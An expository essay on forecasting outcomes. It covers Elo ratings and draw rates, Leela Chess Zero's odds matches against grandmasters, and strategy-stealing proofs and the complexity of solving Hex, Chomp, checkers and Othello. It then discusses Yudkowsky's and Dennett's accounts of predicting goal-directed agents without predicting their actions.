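The prediction takes so little computation because a rating already summarizes a long series of games, each of which may have taken hours. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. With $K = 10$, which FIDE uses for established top players, a draw against someone 400 points weaker lowers a player's rating by about 4 points.

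The formula holds up fairly well. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared it with 1.54 million FIDE-rated games from 2007 to 2010. The formula's curve had the right shape but was too steep. Favourites with a 240-point lead scored about 76% rather than the predicted 80%, and in the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 they scored 88.2%. Multiplying every gap by 5/6 brought the formula close to the results. A commenter suspected that a FIDE rule caused the error. When calculating ratings, FIDE treated any gap above 400 points as 400, so strong players gained points too easily by beating very weak ones.

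*Ratings Are Broken* describes Sonas's later finding that weaker players had been exceeding their expected scores by growing margins since 2012. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the federation compressed all ratings on 1 March 2024 so that expected scores would match its tables.

Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found a similar bias in about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2,000. Underdogs did better than the Elo formula predicts. The formula also ignores the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points. It gives a player rated 2,400 an expected score of about 0.06 against Magnus Carlsen at 2,872. Berg's correction raises this to about 0.15 if the 2,400 player has the white pieces. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900, however, favourites did better than the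 formula predicts, so a correction fitted to human games could make forecasts about engines worse.

### Draws

An expected score of 0.64 could mean winning 64% of games and losing the rest, or winning 28% and drawing 72%. To forecast who will win, we also need the chance of a draw. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found that players with a 100-point lead won 70% of the games that weren't drawn. The formula gives them an expected score of 0.64 with draws included. The two figures agree if 30% of games are drawn, since the favourite then wins 49% and loses 21%.

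Elo's method has no explicit probability for a draw. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that treating a draw as half a win implicitly assumes a particular model of draws. Real draw rates depend on both players' strength as well as the gap between them. Berg found that equally rated people drew between 35% and 55% of their games, and equally rated engines between 46% and 84%, with more draws at higher ratings. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) examined correspondence games, in which players may generally consult engines, between opponents rated exactly 50 points apart. Draws again became more likely as the players' average rating rose, until they were nearly inevitable.

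This affects which outcome class is worth forecasting. A 50-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 0.57. If 84% of the games were draws, the stronger player would win only 15% and lose fewer than 1%. Forecasting that the stronger player won't lose would then be far more accurate than forecasting a win.

Draw rates can also change without a change in ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million games from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28% after freely available engines improved greatly in late 2020. Draws also became more common when the same two people played again with the same colours. Players rated 2,000 after the change drew as often as players rated 2,144 had before it. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think that players at all levels improved by training with the new engines,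 though they could not observe who used them. A shared improvement doesn't change ratings because the formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. The expected scores stayed about right, but predictions based on the old draw rates would have included too many wins.

### Very large gaps and circular results

The formula never makes the favourite certain to win, and upsets do occur. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* lists wins by players rated 776, 877 and 1,022 points below their opponents, the first of them over Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion. For a gap of 1,022 points, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 1 in 360, so a large database should contain a few such games. These three games are curiosities and don't show how often upsets happen, but in Sonas's data, favourites with a lead of 700 to 900 points scored between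 98% and 100%.

The rating gap between a person and a modern engine is much larger and much less certain. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, and adding 300 points to all of them would not change any forecast about those games. Putting human and engine ratings on the same scale therefore requires games between people and engines. If we take the ratings at face value, a player who is 2,000 points behind has an expected score of 1 in 100,000. Nobody has played enough games to check this, and mishaps probably matter more when the expected score is that low. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a computer crash gave a person a draw in one of 38 games. Ratings can reasonably support 99% confidence that a person will lose to an engine, but 99.999% confidence would require knowing a lot about the hardware.

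Ratings also place all players on a single scale, so they can't represent circular results. Suppose A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C. Each result corresponds to a rating lead of about 70 points, so the formula predicts that A will score 69% against C. If C instead scores 60% against A, no set of ratings can fit all three results. The best fit gives the players equal ratings and predicts 50% for each pairing, however many games they play.

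None of these large studies measures how common such circles are. They pool many pairs of players at each rating gap, so the average would hide a favourite who does badly against one particular style. Berg mentions that strong players prepare for the openings a particular opponent likes, which could cause a favourite to do badly in this way. The Go programs that beat every professional but lose to an unusual style of play are a more drastic case.

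### Games at material odds

Rated games all start from the same position, so the formula has no term for the starting position. In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, so an engine can lose even though it is as strong as before. The *'AI chess' directory*, an online reading list, includes a 2020 report that the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when he had an extra knight.

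Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free program that learned chess by playing against itself, has the longest record in such games. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts its rating in normal chess above 3,600. The table lists some of its results from that article, from the project's own posts, such as *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds versions. Every opponent named in the table is a grandmaster.

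| Date | Leela plays without | Opponent | Opponent's thinking time | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a knight | David Navara | rapid and blitz | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | a knight | Awonder Liang | rapid and blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | a knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 4.5–3.5 |
| 2025 | a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 2–14 |
| 2025 | a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4.5–9.5 |
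| November 2025 | a rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| 2026 | a queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but they faced different versions of Leela. Navara faced a strong ordinary network with some adjustments, while Liang faced a network that the developers had trained for odds games. Matthew Sadler reports that the version Navara faced, the first for knight odds, scored 92% without its queen's knight in 1,123 online games against players with an average rating of 2,389. It still lost to Navara, so its success against weaker players was a poor guide to this match.

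Special training helps because an ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. A side without a queen loses to the best replies whatever it does, so the engine has little reason to prefer a move that sets a difficult problem. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors, which can't be exploited but also fails to exploit someone who keeps choosing rock. The odds versions of Leela exploit the mistakes that people tend to make. They also avoid exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman explains, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

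A surprising move from one of these versions can therefore be a mistake against perfect play and still hurt a human opponent's chances. The versions' strength depends on the opponent. According to Kaufman, they do far better in odds games than any normal engine when the opponent is a program trained on human games, but their advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines.

Thinking time matters just as much. Benjamin, whose rating was 2,473, won his match with an hour on the clock, while Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost heavily at the same odds in shorter games. Leela moved almost instantly against Benjamin, so the longer games gave extra time only to him. He won the first two by blocking the position with symmetrical pawns, then lost one and drew five. From Leela's results at rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that moving from blitz to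 classical chess lowers its performance by about 600 rating points.

Ratings become useful again once the handicap and the time control are fixed. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess, a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even against Leela at rook odds, and about 2,600 at knight odds. Removing a rook is therefore roughly equivalent to lowering Leela's rating by more than 1,000 points. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%.

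These break-even ratings are rough. At rook odds in Jerusalem, Leela performed like a player rated 2,321 overall, but 2,417 against titled players. The developers say this is because Leela treats its opponents as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when it is well behind. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. One forum user with an online rating of 2,082 drew three blitz games in a row at rook odds by closing the position and moving his king back and forth. A forecaster who assumes Leela always plays for a win will expect too few draws.

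The queen-for-knight match in the table came from a public challenge with a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes and no extra time. The organisers then added one second a move, which lowered Leela's performance by more than 100 points. Xiong won the prize after losing more than he won on his first day. The next best score was 25–32, and no other grandmaster came close to an even score. Xiong's result is weak evidence that he is the better player at these odds. An evenly matched player would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five if the match had no draws, and Xiong was the most successful of many who tried.

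Online results probably also overstate Leela's strength. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suspects that people who start winning stop playing or give Leela a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing continue. People may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against another person.

A large enough handicap lets almost anyone win. One of Gillen's readers, who had played about fifteen normal games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces whenever possible. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, it had so few possible moves that the reader could check that each was harmless, and didn't need to predict which one Leela would play.

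## Hex and other games with a proved winner and no known winning strategy

Ratings forecast a result from past games, but in the board game Hex, we don't need past games to know that the first player can always win. A short proof shows this for boards of any size, without identifying any winning moves.

Two players play Hex on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually with 11, 13 or 19 cells along each side. Blue moves first and owns the left and right sides, while Red owns the top and bottom. They take turns placing a stone of their colour on any empty cell, and stones never move. The first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain of their stones wins. The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein introduced the game in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash reinvented it a few years later as a graduate student at Princeton.

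It is easy to see how to win on a 3×3 board. Blue starts in the centre, which touches two cells in the left column and two in the right. Whenever Red takes one cell of a pair, Blue takes the other, and ends up with a chain of three stones from left to right. The game quickly gets harder as the board grows. In *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) found that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee on a 5×5 board has seven stones, which confirms a conjecture from 2004.

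### The strategy-stealing argument

Nash's proof supposes that the second player has a winning strategy and derives a contradiction. It relies on three properties of Hex.

Hex cannot end in a draw, because once stones cover the whole board, exactly one player has a winning chain. Roughly, Red can stop Blue from connecting left to right only with an unbroken chain of red stones from top to bottom, which wins the game for Red. This result is harder to prove than it looks. Casco and colleagues note that it is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

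One of the players must have a winning strategy. Hex has no chance or hidden information and always ends, so we can work backwards from the full boards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Otherwise, the opponent can win whatever the player does. Every position, including the empty board, therefore has a winner under perfect play. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) credits the general form of this step, which also allows for draws, to Ernst Zermelo.

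An extra stone in Hex never hurts the player who owns it, because it may help to complete that player's chain and can't block it. This isn't true of extra moves in chess, where a player who would rather pass sometimes has to make a losing move.

Suppose that Red, moving second, has a winning strategy. Blue can place a stone anywhere and then pretend it isn't there. If we ignore that stone, Red is moving first, so Blue can use Red's strategy to reply. As *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) explains, Blue has to swap the colours and reflect the board, because the two players are joining different sides. If the strategy ever calls for the cell that already holds the extra stone, Blue plays anywhere else, and the new stone becomes the extra one. An extra stone can't hurt Blue, so Blue wins. But the players can't both have winning strategies, so Red doesn't have one, and since one of them must, Blue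 does.

The proof doesn't help someone playing Blue, because the strategy that Blue would steal doesn't exist. It also doesn't imply that Blue can start anywhere and win. Hayward's *hex etc* lists two edge cells of the 10×10 board, a1 and a2, as losing openings. A logically omniscient player would know all the winning openings, but the rest of us can know that one exists without being able to find it.

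Moving first is such an advantage that competitions generally use a swap rule, which *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) describes. After the first stone, the second player may swap sides. This gives the second player a winning strategy, because one side must have a winning position after the first stone and the second player can choose that side. Again, the argument shows who can win without showing how, since the second player still has to work out which side to take.

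### Chomp

The same kind of argument works in Chomp, where two players take turns eating from a rectangular bar of chocolate. The top right square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it along with everything that remains below it and to its left.

Suppose the first player starts by eating only the bottom left square. Either this wins, or the second player has a winning reply. Any reply removes a block that would have included the bottom left square if it were still there, so the first player could have started by eating that whole block and left the same position. In both cases, the first player had a winning first move.

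On a 2×2 bar, that move is to eat the bottom left square. This leaves the poisoned square and its two neighbours, one to its left and one below. The second player eats one neighbour, the first player eats the other, and the second player must then eat the poisoned square.

On a 3×3 bar, eating only the bottom left square loses. The second player takes the centre square, which clears the rest of the 2×2 block in that corner and leaves two squares to the left of the poison and two below it. The second player then answers each bite on one arm with a matching bite on the other, until only the poison is left. The first player could have won by opening with the centre square. The argument applies equally to the 2×2 and 3×3 bars, so it can't be used to find the winning move on a larger one.

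### How completely people have solved various games

A game is *ultra-weakly* solved if researchers know the result of perfect play from the start but not how to achieve it. Hex on large boards is the standard example. A game is *weakly* solved if they also have a strategy that achieves this result with a feasible amount of computation. It is *strongly* solved if they know the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

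Computers have found the winning openings on small Hex boards by search. Nash's proof is equally short for all of these boards, but the search time grew quickly with board size. Gao reports in *Why Hex* that solving every opening took seconds on the 6×6 board, minutes on 7×7, hours on 8×8 and months on 9×9, where the hardest opening alone took 111 days.

The 10×10 board has about $10^{46}$ positions, and researchers have solved only a few of its openings. Hayward lists two that win, b9 and e6. Rotating the board 180° gives two more, which is probably why Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, count four. On the 11×11 board, the smallest of the usual sizes, nobody has proved that any particular opening wins. Hayward lists as an open problem whether opening in the middle of the short diagonal always wins. Gao doubts anyone will solve the 11×11 board without a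 far better way to rule out moves before searching them.

Checkers is weakly solved. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Their project began in 1989 and used dozens of computers. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached these positions.

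The forward search covered roughly $10^{14}$ of the about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions in checkers. It could skip the rest because proving that a player can get at least a draw requires considering all of the opponent's moves but only one good reply to each. Since the proof only has to guarantee a draw, it doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. A strong solution would have to cover such positions too.

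In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims a weak solution of Othello, the disc-flipping game, and the result is again a draw. A modified version of an existing Othello program solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions, some 15,000 times as many as the forward search for checkers. Takizawa concedes that the result only just qualifies as a weak solution, since the program still needs a lot of computation to play some positions correctly. Hardware errors are also possible, though Takizawa thinks they are very unlikely to have changed the result. The programs and data are public, so others can check them.

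Connect Four is small enough for a strong solution. Players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to get four in a row. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about $4.53 \times 10^{12}$. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) shows that computing the strong solution no longer takes a supercomputer.

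Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposes a level of solution between weak and strong. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly. A program can therefore use it to exploit any mistake by its opponent, but it leaves out positions that arise only if both players make mistakes. For Connect Four, it requires about 1/9,000 as many positions as a strong solution. Takizawa also semi-strongly solved Othello on a 6×6 board, where an attempt to list every position ran out of storage after four trillion.

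### The difficulty of finding a winning move

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding which player can win from a given Hex position belongs to this class, because a program can follow the lines of play one at a time and keep only the current line in memory. This takes little memory, but the number of lines is enormous.

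A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. Most researchers strongly believe that no such fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. *Playing Games with Algorithms* notes that Even and Tarjan had already proved this for a generalisation of Hex to networks, and that Reisch extended it to the normal board. His theorem is about partly filled boards, since we already know who wins from an empty one. It leaves open how hard it is to win from the start. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) points out that a talented player might be able to win while avoiding the hard positions.

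Bodwin and Grossman determined how hard it is to find a winning first move in two broad classes of games where strategy-stealing guarantees that one exists.

*Poset games* generalise Chomp. Players take turns removing pieces from a collection in which some pieces rank below others. Removing a piece also removes everything below it, and a player who can't move loses. Chomp fits this definition if we leave out the poisoned square. A poset game has a *minimum* if one piece ranks below all the others, as the bottom left square does in Chomp. Bodwin and Grossman prove that finding a winning first move in poset games with a minimum is PSPACE-hard.

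The proof relies on an earlier theorem that deciding who wins a poset game is PSPACE-complete. It takes an arbitrary poset game and adds one piece that ranks below all the others. By strategy-stealing, the first player can win this enlarged game. Taking only the new piece makes the opponent start the original game, so this move wins exactly when the player who starts the original game would lose it. In that case, no other first move wins, because any other move leaves a position that the starting player could have reached in the original game. A fast way to find a winning move in the enlarged game would therefore also give a fast way to tell who wins the original.

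The other class generalises Hex. In a *symmetric Maker-Maker game*, two players take turns claiming items from a finite set. Each has a list of winning combinations, and the first to complete one of their own wins. The two lists must be the same apart from a relabelling of the items. In Hex, the items are cells and the winning combinations are chains. Tic-tac-toe also belongs to this class, although it can end in a draw. Bodwin and Grossman prove that finding an optimal first move is PSPACE-hard, even when draws are impossible and both players have the same list.

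This proof uses Reisch's theorem. The game consists of two copies of a Hex position with Red to move, plus a red token and a blue token. A player can win by claiming both tokens, by claiming the red token and completing a Red win on either board, or by claiming the blue token and completing a Blue win on both boards. If the first player takes the blue token, the opponent must immediately take the red one. If Blue can win the original position, the first player can then win on both boards. If Red can win it, the first player loses, because after the first player moves on one board, the opponent can start on the other and win there as Red. Bodwin and Grossman also show that when Blue can win, taking the blue token is the only winning first move. A method for finding winning first moves would therefore decide who wins any Hex position.

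These theorems don't show that finding a winning opening is PSPACE-hard in Hex or Chomp, because one game can be much easier than the class it belongs to. For example, in one symmetric Maker-Maker game, players claim the lines joining a set of points and try to be the first to own every line within a group of points of a given size. Finding the best first move is trivial because all the lines are equivalent at the start.

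Empty Hex boards differ only in size, so there is just one starting position per size, which seems too few to encode every problem in PSPACE. Bodwin and Grossman explain that proving it PSPACE-hard to solve empty boards would require a breakthrough in complexity theory. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows as games get larger, so they can't show how long the 11×11 board would take to solve.

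### Perfect players and real ones

The proof for Hex lets us predict with certainty that a perfect player who moves first will win, even if we have no idea what moves that player will make. This resembles Vingean uncertainty, but the certainty comes from the rules and the assumption of perfect play, so we don't need evidence that a particular player is good at Hex. Without that assumption, the prediction fails. A beginner who moves first against a strong program on an 11×11 board has a winning strategy available but will almost certainly lose. The proof also doesn't imply that the stronger of two real players will win, because it doesn't account for their strength.

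Checkers shows the same gap between perfect and real play. The game is a draw with perfect play, but the world champion Marion Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook, the program from Schaeffer's project, in a 1992 title match. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. The value of the starting position was the same throughout, so nobody could have used it to predict this change.

Bodwin and Grossman note that even players with limited computing power should prefer to move first in Hex, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. This isn't clearly true in poset games, where a bad first move can turn a winning position into a losing one, as eating only the corner does in 3×3 Chomp.

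They also describe a game in which the player with a winning strategy would probably lose in practice. The first player publishes a program that accepts some inputs and rejects others. The second player wins by naming an input the program accepts. If the second player fails, the first player can win by naming one. If neither does, the second player wins. The second player therefore has a winning strategy, which is to name an input the program accepts if there is one and otherwise do nothing.

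But the first player can pick a secret number, scramble it with a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and publish a program that accepts only inputs that scramble to the same result. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, the second player cannot feasibly find such an input. The first player then reveals the secret number and wins.

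## A driver, a thermostat and a dinner guest

The rules of chess and Hex define what counts as winning. Outside games, a forecaster has to find out what someone wants before predicting that they will get it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident enough of catching his flight to accept the ride.

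If the route has 20 junctions with three options each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, so a passenger who finds the options equally likely has almost no chance of predicting the right one. To predict the arrival, Yudkowsky only has to trust his friend's intentions, planning and knowledge of the city. He can believe that his friend knows the city without knowing where the roads lead or exactly what the friend knows about them. He would make the same forecast if the drive began in another district, even though every turn might be different.

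He also assumes that the car works, that there is enough time, and that no accident has blocked the only road. A willing and competent friend can still fail if any of these assumptions is false.

We can often predict an outcome without working through the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. But we can also use the same rule to work out which side is up after 37 minutes. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that his model of his friend predicts the destination but none of the turns.

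### The thermostat objection

Richard Kennaway, commenting on the essay, saw nothing strange in predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely. They can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. At most, they can predict that it will run more at night than during the day. Kennaway argued that all control systems work like this. A control system measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a target, so its actions depend on disturbances that the forecaster can't foresee. He thought the same was true of the driver and Kasparov, who do whatever gets them closer to their goals at the time.

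A short calculation makes the thermostat's reliability precise. Let $x$ be the temperature of the room and $T$ the target. Let $d$ be the rate at which everything except the heating and cooling system warms or cools the room. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k(x - T) + d$$

The first term is the system's correction. It cools a room that is too warm and heats one that is too cold, and it works harder the further the temperature is from the target. The constant $k$ sets how hard. (A household thermostat usually just switches the heating on and off, so the equation is a simplification.)

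Suppose $d$ varies unpredictably but never exceeds $D$ in either direction. The temperature still settles within $D/k$ of the target, which is 2 degrees when $k = 0.5$ per hour and $D = 1$ degree per hour. At 2 degrees from the target, the system corrects the temperature by 0.5 × 2 = 1 degree per hour, enough to cancel the strongest disturbance. Further away, the correction is stronger than any disturbance.

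Mathematicians turn this reasoning into a proof with a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity that measures how far a system is from where it should end up, and that provably falls along every path the system could take. Here we can use the squared error, $V = (x - T)^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2k(x - T)^2 + 2(x - T)d \;\le\; -2|x - T|\,\big(k|x - T| - D\big)$$

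If the error is larger than $D/k$, the right side is negative and $V$ falls. So a room outside the 2-degree band moves towards it, and a room inside the band stays there. The proof covers all weather because it never uses the value of $d$ at any particular time. It also gives a limit on how long the correction takes. A room that starts 10 degrees too cold is at most $2 + 8e^{-0.5t}$ degrees from the target after $t$ hours, or about 2.4 degrees after six hours.

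To simulate the room instead, we would need to know the weather hour by hour, and the answer would hold only for that weather. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay mentioned interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks the lowest and highest value each number could have. This can be even worse than simulating with exact numbers, because when a process keeps correcting its own errors, the computed range can be huge even though the real error is small.

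We can see this by tracking the thermostat's error hour by hour. The new error is the old error, minus half the old error, plus a disturbance of up to 1 degree either way. Suppose the old error is between −2 and 2 degrees. A program that treats the two mentions of the old error as separate unknowns widens the range to ±4 degrees after one hour, ±7 after two and ±11.5 after three. If we first simplify the rule to half the old error plus the disturbance, the range stays at ±2.

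Because the guarantee covers all weather, it describes the worst case. If the disturbance rises and falls once a day, with a peak of 1 degree per hour, the temperature swings by only about 1.8 degrees either side of the target. If the disturbance cycles once an hour instead, the swing is less than 0.2 degrees. The guarantee also requires strong enough heating. If the heating can warm the room by at most 3 degrees per hour and a broken window cools it by 4, the room gets colder however well the thermostat works. More generally, a controller has to correct errors faster than they grow, which may be impossible in a chaotic system.

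### How much the objection proves

One reader replied that Kennaway was making Yudkowsky's own point, that people don't predict the effects of intelligence by running a simulation. Kennaway answered that people often don't predict unintelligent things this way either. Yudkowsky had given the solar system as an example of something we must simulate step by step. Kennaway said that astronomers work out the shape of each body's orbit, add corrections for the pull of the other planets, and calculate a future position directly. Astronomers can do this, but the most precise modern tables of planetary positions come from step-by-step calculation, so Yudkowsky's example was fair.

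Kennaway seems to be right on the main point. Unpredictable actions with a predictable result are a normal feature of control systems, even very simple ones. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this in his essay. He calls "intelligence" too narrow a word for such cases and prefers "optimization process", a term he also applies to natural selection.

But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict for a different reason than Kasparov's moves are. Anyone who knows the thermostat's rule and the current temperature can say what it will do next, and can't predict further ahead only because they don't know the weather. A passenger with a good map and a traffic report could predict most of the driver's turns. A club player can see everything on the board that Kasparov sees and still can't predict his moves. Kennaway acknowledged these differences, writing that we know exactly how the thermostat chooses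 its actions, know almost enough to copy the driver, and know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins. He regarded this last gap as ordinary ignorance.

It is ordinary ignorance, but it also defines Vingean uncertainty. The thermostat doesn't qualify, because a person with a thermometer and a switch could do its job. Like the expert who has seen the prize, the driver qualifies because he knows something his passenger doesn't. Kasparov qualifies even when both players have the same information.

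The evidence for the forecasts also differs. We can use a description of the thermostat's mechanism to prove that it will work. We have no such description of Kasparov, so we rely on his record. Kennaway thought the record was enough, since it shows that Kasparov can beat ordinary grandmasters.

### The pinball objection

A Lyapunov function can also explain why a pinball reliably reaches the hole at the bottom, even though its path is hard to calculate. The ball has energy from its height and motion, and loses some whenever it rubs or bounces against something, so it must eventually come to rest at a low point. One reader noted that this depends on friction as well as gravity, since a ball that never lost energy would keep bouncing. The pins must also be passive, because the powered bumpers in a real pinball machine add energy. So an unpredictable path to a predictable end is not enough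 to distinguish a driver, or even a thermostat, from a falling ball.

Some replies suggested changing the setup as a better test. If we raise the hole or put a barrier around it, the ball ends up somewhere else. One reader pointed out that water under gravity never climbs a small rise to reach a longer descent on the other side. Another offered superfluids as a counterexample, presumably thinking of liquid helium, which can creep over the rim of a cup. A third answered that even superfluids don't enter a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one later. A driver, however, will head away from the airport to reach a faster road.

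The psychologist William James drew the same contrast in 1890. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way, they press against it. Romeo moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed goal, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks them.

The thermostat adapts to obstacles better than the filings do, but not as well as Romeo. It can offset a cold spell that nobody foresaw, but it won't close an open window, and if someone puts a candle under its sensor, it will let the room go cold. So the forecast of 20°C holds only if heating can offset the disturbance and the sensor reads the room's temperature correctly. The forecast that the driver will reach the airport should hold even if a road is closed, and perhaps even if he gets a flat tyre, since he could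 call a taxi.

For the driver, a Lyapunov function would be the time left to the airport by the best route. It falls even while the car is heading away from the airport. The passenger can't calculate it without a map, so he relies on the driver's ability to estimate it. In a won chess position, the equivalent would be the number of moves to a forced checkmate. In most positions nobody can calculate this number, so confidence in a strong player has to come from other evidence, such as past results.

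Other readers attributed the pinball's reliability to the people who designed the machine. One described the machine as a process for moving coins in through a slot and out through a locked door. Readers then disagreed about whether gravity, or everything else, also counts as an optimization process. One side said that optimization is a matter of degree and that a pebble scores very low, while the other thought that a concept covering everything would be useless. Forecasters need to know which changes in circumstances would alter the result, but they don't have to settle this dispute.

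### Dennett's Martian and the telephone call

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how people predict one another so well while knowing so little about what goes on inside each other. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means using its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

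The *intentional stance* is predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it acts on them sensibly. Under Dennett's rules for doing this, we start by assuming that people believe the truths that matter to them and that they have had the chance to learn. We also assume that they want ordinary things such as food, comfort and survival. We make exceptions only when we have a specific reason. Yudkowsky follows the first rule when he assumes that a local friend knows the roads.

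Dennett compares the stances by adapting Robert Nozick's thought experiment about Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. One Martian enters a forecasting contest with a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She then tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully.

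The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after an enormous calculation. It has to work out, for example, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid hitting another vehicle. The human knows nothing about the junction. To a Martian who had never heard of beliefs and goals, the human's success would look like magic, because it would see no way to know that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

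The human's prediction takes far less computation than the Martian's, but it is less reliable. Dennett calls it "a bit risky". If the cars were going to collide, the Martian would know and the human wouldn't. The story is also a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often people who promise to come home with a guest actually do.

The Martian's calculation also leaves something out. Suppose the Martian predicts every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. If it calculates only what actually happens, it won't notice that countless other movements, by any number of other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Someone who knows that the broker wants to buy the shares can also predict what he will do if his telephone is broken.

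Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian that competes with a human must already think of the human as having beliefs and wanting to win. A member of his audience in Oxford added that the Martian could also use physics to predict the human's forecast, so the forecast wouldn't surprise it. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that the forecast came true, because the human had so little of the information the Martian had needed.

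Dennett regards the vagueness of such forecasts as a strength. We may be confident that a politician will side with the unions against her party, even though we can't predict her exact words. Vague forecasts can also be chained together. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, the president would meet the cabinet and remove him from his duties, reporters would write about it, editorials would comment on their stories, and readers would write letters about the editorials. Even in chess, where we can't be sure of the opponent's next move, Dennett thinks that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. We can rule out most of the others because we know that the opponent wants to win.

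The human observer doesn't know which route Mrs Gardner's caller will take, since nobody mentioned it. That ignorance doesn't come from the caller being a better driver, so this isn't a case of Vingean uncertainty. But the example does explain why predicting from an agent's goals can take so little computation, whether or not the agent is more capable than the forecaster.

Dennett also applies the method to a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. This belief and desire don't help us predict anything, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and invented them to fit. The method suits a thermostat a little better, which can have perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But nothing in the device ties these beliefs to heat, since the same mechanism could control the water in a tank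 or the speed of a train.

### From goals alone to full simulation

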